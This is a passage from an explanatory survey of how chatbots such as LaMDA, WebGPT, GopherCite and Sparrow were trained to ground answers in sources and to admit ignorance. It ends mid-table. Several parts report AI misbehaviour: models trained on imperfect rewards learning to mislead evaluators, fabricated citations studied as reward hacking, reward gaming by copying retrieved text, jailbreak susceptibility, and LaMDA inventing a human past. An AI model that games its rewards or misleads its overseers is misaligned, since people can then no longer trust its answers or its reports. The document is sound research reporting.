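Gao and colleagues used a stricter test, applying the AIS standard to each sentence and accepting only evidence that the system had collected. For LaMDA's conversational answers, 16.0 per cent of sentences passed before revision and 27.1 per cent after. These figures are much lower than 73.2 per cent partly because the groundedness raters could look for support anywhere. Gao and colleagues also counted every sentence, including ones like "I agree", which need no source.

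### Whether safety training made LaMDA more grounded

The experiment does not show whether teaching a chatbot to be safe also makes it more factual. The quality and safety stage brought a 10-point gain, but it filtered candidate responses for safety, ranked them for quality, and taught the model to imitate 800,000 selected turns. Google reported no version with the safety training alone.

Quality training is at least as plausible a cause. Workers rated quality under instructions that treated a factually wrong response as not making sense, and the ranking gives sensibleness three times the weight of either of the other two properties. A discriminator trained on those ratings should therefore favour accurate replies to some extent.

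The safety rules also cover misinformation, but workers applied that label to only 1,260 of 48,348 responses (2.6 per cent). The safety score combines all the rules, so it is impossible to tell how much the misinformation rules contributed. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), who introduced the chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, note that LaMDA's developers collected labels for individual rules but did not use them separately.

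A better experiment would compare four versions of the model: one with neither quality nor safety training, one with only quality training, one with only safety training, and one with both. It would also have to exclude the selected turns or select them separately for each version.

The evidence is better on whether groundedness training weakens safety, because LaMDA can be compared directly with a version that had only quality and safety training. Adding the toolset changed the safety score from 94.6 to 95.2 per cent and sensibleness from 92.8 to 92.3 per cent, and both changes are small enough to be chance. In one conversation, LaMDA looked up the price of Ford shares and reported it correctly, then repeatedly declined to give financial advice when the user kept asking whether to buy.

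Other ways of making a model more truthful can make it less safe. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that edits to a model's internal workings that increased truthfulness could also make it easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. It traced this to certain attention heads, components that carry information between words, that were involved in both refusal and hallucination. It proposed a fine-tuning method that separates the two and protects the part responsible for refusals. LaMDA was taught to look facts up, and its developers did not edit such components directly, which may be why no similar loss of safety appeared.

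### Claims that the measures miss

Groundedness leaves out some claims that a chatbot might make up. Thoppilan and colleagues exempt claims about people who are not publicly known, such as "I baked three cakes last week", because LaMDA may be speaking for an improvised persona. The instructions to raters also exclude claims about the speaker or the user, so LaMDA's groundedness would not have fallen if it had said that it loved to surf.

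When asked whether it had ever bullied anyone, LaMDA replied that in first grade it had told a girl her hair looked like a Brillo pad. Thoppilan and colleagues give this reply as an example of the effects of safety training, and it is milder than the original model's. But LaMDA made up the childhood, and the published safety rules do not prohibit a chatbot from posing as a person.

A citation can make such a claim look better supported. Asked how long pickles take to ferment, LaMDA wrote, "I ferment them for a few days to a few hours", described what it usually does, and linked to a recipe. The rating instructions treat any response with a web address as containing a factual claim, so raters would at least have checked this one. The link would count towards citation accuracy whatever the recipe said.

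Thoppilan and colleagues state that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) repeat the point in the blog post that announced *LaMDA*, and describe the work on safety and grounding as very early.

Progress was also mostly limited to simple questions of fact. A user asked when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, and LaMDA correctly replied, with a source, that there was no evidence he had. A few turns later, it said that he had brought back rocks from the moon. In a separate test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and answered questions about the mountain. About 30 per cent of its responses contained facts that workers could not trace to a known source.

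Google built Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, on a much smaller version of LaMDA. Bard also drew on information from the web. Google's chief executive announced it in February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), promising "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". But Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system (Fortune, 2023). A telescope in Chile had taken the first such image in 2004, 17 years before the Webb's launch. Google's shares fell nearly 8 per cent after Reuters reported the mistake.

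## Training chatbots to cite sources people accept, 2021–2023

LaMDA learned to add web addresses by imitating replies that workers had rewritten. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow also learned from people's choices between competing answers shown with their evidence. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) explain in *WebGPT* that checking whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expert knowledge and a lot of searching. Deciding whether a quoted passage supports the claim is much easier, and raters agree with each other more often when they do this.

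### WebGPT

WebGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that uses a text-only web browser. At each step it reads the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, then issues a command, such as searching Bing, following a link or scrolling. One command saves an extract from the page as a quote, along with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model reads the question and its saved quotes and writes an answer of about a paragraph, with numbered references.

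The model first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people used the same browser to answer questions. Most questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models, each with its quotes. Their instructions were to assess the trustworthiness of the sources and the support for each claim before choosing the better answer overall, and to give unsupported information the most weight, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question. They did no research of their own and could accept common knowledge without a source.

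Only the overall choice went into training. Nakano and colleagues used it to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and produces a score $r$. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a contractor would choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

An answer with a one-point lead has a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88 per cent. An answer can gain points by being better supported, but also by being clearer or by quoting sources that merely look good.

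Nakano and colleagues used these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection, in which the model writes several answers and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Selection worked better. Contractors preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. This may be because 64 attempts let the model visit many more pages, and the reward model can identify afterwards which visits were useful. Combining the two methods added little, perhaps because both rely on the same imperfect reward model and because reinforcement learning makes the model's attempts less varied.

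The best system chose each answer from 64 written by the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. On ELI5 questions that it had not trained on, contractors preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. New contractors, shown WebGPT's answers without references, preferred them to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69 per cent of the time, so this figure measures the quality of the writing and content, not of the citations.

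On TruthfulQA, the set of questions built around popular misconceptions, 75 per cent of WebGPT's answers were true and 54 per cent were both true and informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it sensibly answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people nearby. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it used an unreliable page and answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

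Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to pick quotes that raters will find convincing, even if the quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

### GopherCite

GopherCite passes the user's question unchanged to Google Search, and a model with 280 billion parameters reads long stretches of the resulting pages. The model then writes a short answer, followed by a page title and one quotation. While the model is quoting, the software lets it choose only words that continue an exact passage from the page, so the quotation is always real, though the answer may still be wrong. Without this constraint, the fine-tuned model quoted accurately about 75 per cent of the time.

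Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation, and chose the one they preferred. They also marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a sensible reply to the question, and supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this, but the answer was not plausible because it didn't explain why. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a full date that did not appear in the quoted lines, so the answer was plausible but not supported.

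Menick and colleagues collected 33,242 rated pairs of answers, using only raters whose preferences had closely matched the researchers'. They trained a smaller reward model to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether they would find an answer plausible and supported. Like the raters, this model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not detect when the next paragraph undercut the quoted one.

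The main test used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, and 121 from ELI5. Three raters judged each answer, and the table shows the share that a majority found both plausible and supported. For the last GopherCite row, the system chose from 64 candidate answers to each Natural Questions question and 16 to each ELI5 question.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
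|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5% | not tested |

Selecting from many answers again brought the largest gains, of 20 to 30 points over a single fine-tuned answer. The margins of error are six or seven points either way, so it is unclear from the table whether reinforcement learning helps once the system selects from many answers. In direct comparisons, raters preferred GopherCite's best answers to human ones 49.5 per cent of the time on Natural Questions and 42.9 per cent of the time on ELI5, where the human answers were popular Reddit answers containing links.

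GopherCite can also abstain, and outputs "I don't know" if the reward model scores even its best answer below a threshold. A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer but better answers. When the system attempted 70 per cent of the questions, raters accepted more than 90 per cent of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80 per cent on ELI5.

If the system answers all of 100 Natural Questions items, it gives about 80 acceptable answers and 20 bad ones. If it answers only 70, it gives about 63 acceptable answers and seven bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers but withholds 17 good ones. On ELI5, answering 70 questions instead of 100 changes the totals from about 67 acceptable and 33 bad answers to 56 and 14, which avoids 19 bad answers but withholds 11 good ones. Declining was therefore a better tradeoff on the harder ELI5 questions. Whether it is worthwhile on the easier Natural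 Questions items depends on how much more harm a bad answer does than no answer.

Acceptable answers were not always true, as the reply about Red Bull giving people wings showed. On TruthfulQA, 22.2 per cent of GopherCite's answers were both truthful and informative, only one percentage point more than for the original model, which gave no quotations. WebGPT did much better, although the two tests used different procedures. One possible reason is that WebGPT's contractors considered how trustworthy each source was, while GopherCite treated every page that Google returned as reliable. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

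A single quotation also cannot support some true claims. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Establishing this would take a list of every president's occupations.

### Sparrow

Sparrow extends this approach to whole conversations. It is based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At each turn, it can reply directly or write a query for Google Search. If it searches, it receives a fragment of up to 500 characters from one page and uses it to reply. The user sees the fragment beside the reply.

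A chatbot should not look for evidence when someone asks "How are you?", and a reply can be inappropriate even when a good source supports it. Glaese and colleagues therefore also wrote 23 rules for Sparrow to follow. Some forbid threats, stereotypes and financial advice. Others forbid Sparrow from claiming to have a body, feelings or opinions, so "I absolutely love to surf" would break the rules even if a source mentioned surfing.

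In one task, raters read part of a conversation and chose the best of four possible replies, two with evidence and two without. Their choices showed both which replies were good and when evidence was useful. Raters also judged whether each reply was plausible and supported. In the other task, each rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and reported whether the chatbot had done so.

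The choices trained a preference model, and the attempts to break rules trained a rule model. In use, Sparrow writes eight candidate replies, four without searching and four based on search results. The system ranks them by

$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is the candidate's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the candidate follows rule $i$. A candidate scores 0.5 if its preference score is average and every $q_i$ is 1.

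The formula lowers a reply's score a lot for breaking several rules but only a little for breaking one. Suppose a well-sourced reply scores one point above average for preference, so its first factor is 0.73. It almost certainly follows 22 rules but has only a 10 per cent chance of following the rule against medical advice. If the product covers all 23 rules, its second factor is $0.1^{1/23} \approx 0.90$ and its total is 0.66, which is higher than the total for a reply that follows every rule but scores only average for preference.

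Reinforcement learning uses a similar combination as its reward, adding the preference score to the average rule score on a common scale, with smaller rewards for correct format and brevity. Sparrow's training used ordinary questions, hostile questions written by people and by another language model, and conversations in which Sparrow wrote both sides.

When the finished Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters judged 78 per cent of its replies both plausible and supported, in a sample of 220. The original Chinchilla, given written instructions and made to search every time, reached 61 per cent. It reached 71 per cent when it could choose from eight candidate replies, so choosing among candidates explains much of the improvement. Sparrow gave evidence in 84 per cent of the turns where raters thought it necessary. Multiplying 84 per cent by 78 per cent suggests that about two-thirds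 of those turns received an acceptable reply with evidence.

Raters who were trying to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The 78 per cent figure, by contrast, comes from ordinary questions.

When Glaese and colleagues trained only for preference, raters liked the chatbot's replies much better, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule reward and hostile conversations to the training reduced violations while keeping most of the chatbot's appeal to raters. But Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. They had less training data for these rules, and Sparrow often found convincing pages to support a forbidden answer. Many of the raters who chose between replies had also never done the rule-breaking task, so they may have picked replies that broke a rule without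 knowing it.

The researchers also checked the truth of replies in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the original model, which could not search. They rated 63 per cent of Sparrow's replies fully true, compared with 44 per cent of the original model's. They rated about 80 per cent of Sparrow's replies at least mostly true. This is some evidence that training a chatbot to make supported statements also improves its accuracy, though the researchers were judging their own system and the questions were not designed to be difficult.

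### Auditing commercial search engines

By early 2023, several companies offered search engines that, like these research systems, wrote answers with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four of them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, putting 1,450 queries to each. The queries ranged from old Google searches to Oxford entrance-exam essay questions.

Citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, covers every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, can also count partial support:

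$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}}+T_{\text{part}}}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of citations, and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that support their whole statement. $T_{\text{part}}$ is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

One answer in the audit, about the James Webb Space Telescope, had three sentences:

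1. The telescope is designed to look into the dusty clouds where stars form. This sentence has no citation.
2. It has taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, and has captured the Pillars of Creation, a feature of the Eagle Nebula. The first cited page, from NASA, reports only that Webb confirmed a planet, so it gives no support. The second supports the part about the Pillars.
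3. It will study the next object to arrive from interstellar space. The cited page fully supports this.

Citations fully support one of the three sentences, so recall is 1/3. Only the last of the three citations counts, so precision is also 1/3. If the NASA page had reported the first direct image, neither page alone would support the whole second sentence, but the two together would. Recall would rise to 2/3 and precision to 3/3. The planet claim, which Bard also made in its launch advertising, would still be false.

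On average across the four engines, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of statements, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the statement they accompanied. The engines differed widely:

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
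| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat's answers seemed the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one statement in nine. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness score. Liu, Zhang and Liang report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. That figure matches the correlation across the four engines in the table, which are too few to establish a general pattern.

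Their explanation is that copying from sources makes citations accurate but answers less relevant. Bing Chat's wording was the closest to its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which its sources supported but which did not answer the question.

The audit shows that people can find an answer helpful even when most of it lacks support. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness would therefore do little to improve the citations. The audit does not establish whether human preferences caused the bad citations, because it does not show how any of the engines had been trained.

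### Do people notice bad citations?

Later studies of human preferences support this worry, though not in every setting. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from chatbots that could search the web. Citations that supported an answer's claims made it more likely to win, with a statistical weight of 0.29. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much, with a weight of 0.27. A reward model trained on these votes would reward a chatbot for adding citations, but would give little extra reward for checking them.

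Users of *SciArena* (2025), who compared answers about scientific literature, were less impressed by the number of citations and clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people judging research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations. They tended to reject answers whose citations did not match the reference list. But readers can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so this finding does not show that people check what the sources contain.

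Optimizing for human approval can make this weakness worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers instead used a reward based on correct answers, correctness increased but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

Such rewards may lead chatbots to invent citations, but this is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 openly available models, some trained only to predict the next word and others trained further. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the others. A simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations favoured the further-trained models' output 86 per cent of the time, mainly because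 that output contained more citations.

However, the extra fabrication was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted. The models may also have just been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may cause fake citations, but that proving this would require changing the reward during training.

### Replacing the human judge

More recent methods get their judgements of citations elsewhere. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the model itself. The model reads a long document $C$, writes a statement $r$ and cites a set of sentences $E$. The system then measures how probable the model finds its own statement with only the cited sentences, and with everything except them:

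$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

If the statement has a probability of 0.4 with only the cited sentences and 0.05 without them, the reward is $\log(0.4/0.05) \approx 2.1$. For an irrelevant citation, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.5, which gives a reward of about −2.3.

Chuang and colleagues used this reward to pick the best of ten possible citations for each statement, then trained the model to prefer these to its original ones. They tested it on five kinds of long-document task, with a separate model, GPT-4o, scoring the citations. The combined score for citation recall and precision rose from 73.8 to 77.9 out of 100, and selecting again after training raised it to 79.1. The answers were about as correct as before.

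Selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on them could learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. On HotpotQA, one of the five sets of questions, the model scored 64.1 before training, 71.5 after training with this correction, and 60.5 after training without it.

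SelfCite rewards a model for citing the text that led it to make a statement, but that text doesn't always support the statement. If a model misreads "profits fell" as "profits rose", removing the misread sentence may make the false statement less likely. A citation to that sentence would then earn a high reward even though the sentence contradicts the statement.

Other systems use a separate language model as the judge. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to write research reports, and part of the reward was for citations that support their claims. On a test of scientific reports that includes citation quality, the model's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 during reinforcement learning. The reward also covered content, format and searching, so the citation reward explains only part of the gain. Shao and colleagues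 say a model can inflate its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. Their system can write new scoring criteria during training to penalize such tricks.

The judge's instructions also matter. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge labels a claim "fully supported" if the source backs most of the information in it. Some of those claims would fail the AIS standard, which requires support for all of the information. Citation support makes up 60 per cent of the citation reward and formatting the other 40 per cent, so well-formatted but unsupported citations can still receive part of the reward. Better judges may help. *CiteEval* (2025) reports that its GPT-4o-based judge matched human ratings substantially better than earlier automatic judges did.

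*FineRef* (2026) trains a model to edit its own answers. The model drafts an answer with citations, names the type of error in each citation, and writes a corrected version. Training rewards it for identifying the errors, for the quality of both versions, and for improving on the draft. The errors it names are checked against automatically produced labels.

Researchers still use human judgement to train models to cite. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) asked people which of two Wikipedia sentences more needed a citation. Models agreed with them only a little over 60 per cent of the time, and tended to miss the need for citations in sentences with numbers or people's names. Training on these preferences about where to cite improved agreement by an average of 5.76 per cent, but it does not teach a model whether the source supports the claim.

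*ATTRICITE* (2026) bases its rewards on the citations in published papers. A model with 4 billion parameters reads a passage that cites another paper, searches for that paper, and receives a reward only if it finds the one cited. Calculating this reward takes little computation, but the model receives nothing for finding a different paper that supports the passage just as well, and it receives the full reward for finding a paper that was cited by mistake.

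## How fine-tuning can teach guessing or admitting ignorance, 2023–2025

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow could all look for a source before answering. Many of the chatbots that people began using in late 2022 and 2023 answered from memory, using facts they had learned while being trained to predict text. An answer from memory gives the user no source to check, even when it is correct. Researchers can only check it afterwards, against an answer key or an encyclopedia, so their experiments measure whether answers are true.

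A chatbot that answers from memory should at least admit when it doesn't know something, but fine-tuning can make it less likely to do so. A typical training example pairs a question with a good answer written by a person. If the answer contains a fact the model never learned, the example trains the model to assert something it has no basis for. In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others suggested that such examples teach models to make things up.

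### Training on unfamiliar facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model that had not yet been fine-tuned. The questions had short answers taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" was Hubbard County.

They first had to find out which answers the model knew. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four sample questions and answers. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 others drawn at random from its likely wordings, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

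- **Highly known (24 per cent):** the most probable answer was right all ten times.
- **Maybe known (23 per cent):** the most probable answer was right some of the time.
- **Weakly known (17 per cent):** the most probable answer was never right, but at least one random answer was.
- **Unknown (36 per cent):** all 170 answers were wrong.

Next, they fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying only the mix of categories between copies. The training and test questions shared no names or answers, so training could not supply any of the test answers. A fall in test accuracy therefore meant the model had become worse at using facts it already had.

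The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the examples were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent. By then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all the examples and accuracy had fallen to 38.8 per cent. Removing the unknown examples barely changed the peak but prevented most of the later fall.

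A simple formula fitted the results well, accounting for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. In the half-and-half mix, learning every unknown example should produce a fall of $8.3 \times 0.5 \approx 4.2$ points, which matches the observed fall.

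The damage was greatest when all the examples came from the unknown category:

| Trained only on facts that were | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The last column covers questions that the original model had answered correctly all ten times. After long training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of them wrong. Training on maybe-known facts gave higher overall accuracy than training only on highly known ones, mainly because it improved the model's answers to questions that it only sometimes got right.

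The harm also spread to types of question missing from the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model had learned a general habit of answering without any basis in its knowledge.

Another possibility is that the new facts overwrote old ones. The experiment counts a wrong answer as a hallucination whether the model has forgotten the fact or still stores it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) favours this explanation, attributing the effect mainly to interference between new facts and stored facts with similar internal representations. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities during training reduced the interference and still let the model learn the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*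 (2025) offers the simpler remedy of adding a few examples of facts the model already knows late in training.

### What a model falls back on

Forgetting cannot explain the results of Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They changed the answers attached to unfamiliar training questions and watched how the model's guesses changed. Their hypothesis is that a model unable to learn the individual answers learns the best single guess for all of them:

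$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, and $s_i$ is its target answer or reward. $P$ is a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ does not depend on $x_i$, so the formula describes a guess made without reading the question.

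They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to the pattern in its training data. On familiar questions, it still favoured the right letter.

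The same approach can teach a model to abstain. For trivia questions, Kang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the training data:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know".
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

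Admissions of ignorance in the training data have to match the gaps in the model's own knowledge, so a dataset made for one model may not suit another.

Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. With four options, a blind guess is worth $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing scored better on average, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining carried no penalty, the model learned to abstain.

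Kang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to write biographies and plot summaries, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They used a reward model to predict these scores, because checking every response during training was too slow and expensive. But reward models have gaps in their knowledge too, and one trained on GPT-3.5's responses scored unfamiliar claims much too high. Training the reward model on Llama 2's own responses, in which most unfamiliar claims were false, prevented this. In biographies, the share of true facts was 47 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 53 per cent with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses and 64 per cent with the one trained on Llama 2's. In plot summaries, the shares were 45, 54 and 80 per cent.

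The responses became less informative when the subject was unfamiliar. Asked about the television puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model with ordinary fine-tuning described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

### Teaching a model to express uncertainty

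Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", using the half-and-half mix. The model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. For every 100 test questions, this works out as:

| Training labels for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
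| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about seven correct ones. Long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. This is consistent with the original problem being either a habit of guessing or interference from new facts, because the relabelled examples no longer contain new facts.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had already developed a method that keeps the correct answer and adds a statement of confidence. They first ask the original model every training question and compare its answers with the key. Each training example then gives the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and ends with "I am sure" if the original model got the question right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. The model therefore still trains on facts it doesn't know, but Zhang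 and colleagues made only one pass through the data, and the experiments on PaLM suggest that training on unfamiliar facts does harm mainly when it continues for longer.

After training, the model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues combined the probabilities of the answer and of "sure" into a confidence value. They then measured average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones by confidence. If two of four answers are correct, average precision is 1 when they rank first and second, but $(1/3 + 2/4)/2 \approx 0.42$ when they rank third and fourth.

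R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but several of the gains were very small. The clearest gains were in the largest model, LLaMA-13B. Its average precision on MMLU rose from 51.9 to 68.9 out of 100 in subjects it had been trained on, and from 67.4 to 77.4 in other subjects. On ParaRel, another set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse on unfamiliar subjects, scoring 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

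R-Tuning's results look stronger on unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts. On three sets of these questions, LLaMA-13B refused at least 95 per cent after R-Tuning and at most 12 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But refusal is the correct response to every question in these sets, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

A variant of R-Tuning works without an answer key. It asks the model each question ten times and measures how much the answers vary:

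$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q),$$

where $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer $a_j$ to question $q$. Ten identical answers give $u = 0$, while an even split between two answers gives $u = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The half of the questions with the highest values receive the "unsure" label. This variant usually ranked answers at least as well as the original method. Its weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake ten times, in which case the training example labels the question "sure".

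### Ranking responses by factual accuracy

An "I don't know" label suits a question with one short answer, but a biography may contain 20 claims, of which the model knows 15. Writing an ideal biography for each model would be expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, avoided this by ranking responses that the model had already written.

They had Llama models write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 then split every response into separate claims. A response's truthfulness score is the average over its claims, and Tian and colleagues compared two ways of calculating it:

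- **Checking against Wikipedia:** an automatic tool called FActScore judges whether the relevant article supports each claim. The score is the share of claims with support.
- **Measuring the model's confidence:** GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

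For any two responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score is treated as preferred. Ten biographies of one person yield 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

To train on these pairs, Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ln \rho(y_w) - \ln \rho(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

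The terms are:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such triples.
- $\rho(y)$ is a ratio, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It measures how much more or less likely response $y$ has become.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a fixed copy of the model, made before this training began.
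- $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the fixed copy. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in probabilities is enough to make the loss low.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the function that WebGPT's reward model used to predict preferences. Here it gives the predicted probability that $y_w$ is the better response.

At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the input to $\sigma$ is 0, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred biography and halves that of the rejected one. The input becomes $0.5\,(\ln 2 + \ln 2) \approx 0.69$, $\sigma$ rises to 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. If the probabilities moved the opposite way, the loss would be 1.10.

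Tian and colleagues tested the method on people and conditions that were not in the training data. These are the average numbers of facts per response for versions of Llama 2, according to FActScore:

| Version | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong | Medical: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
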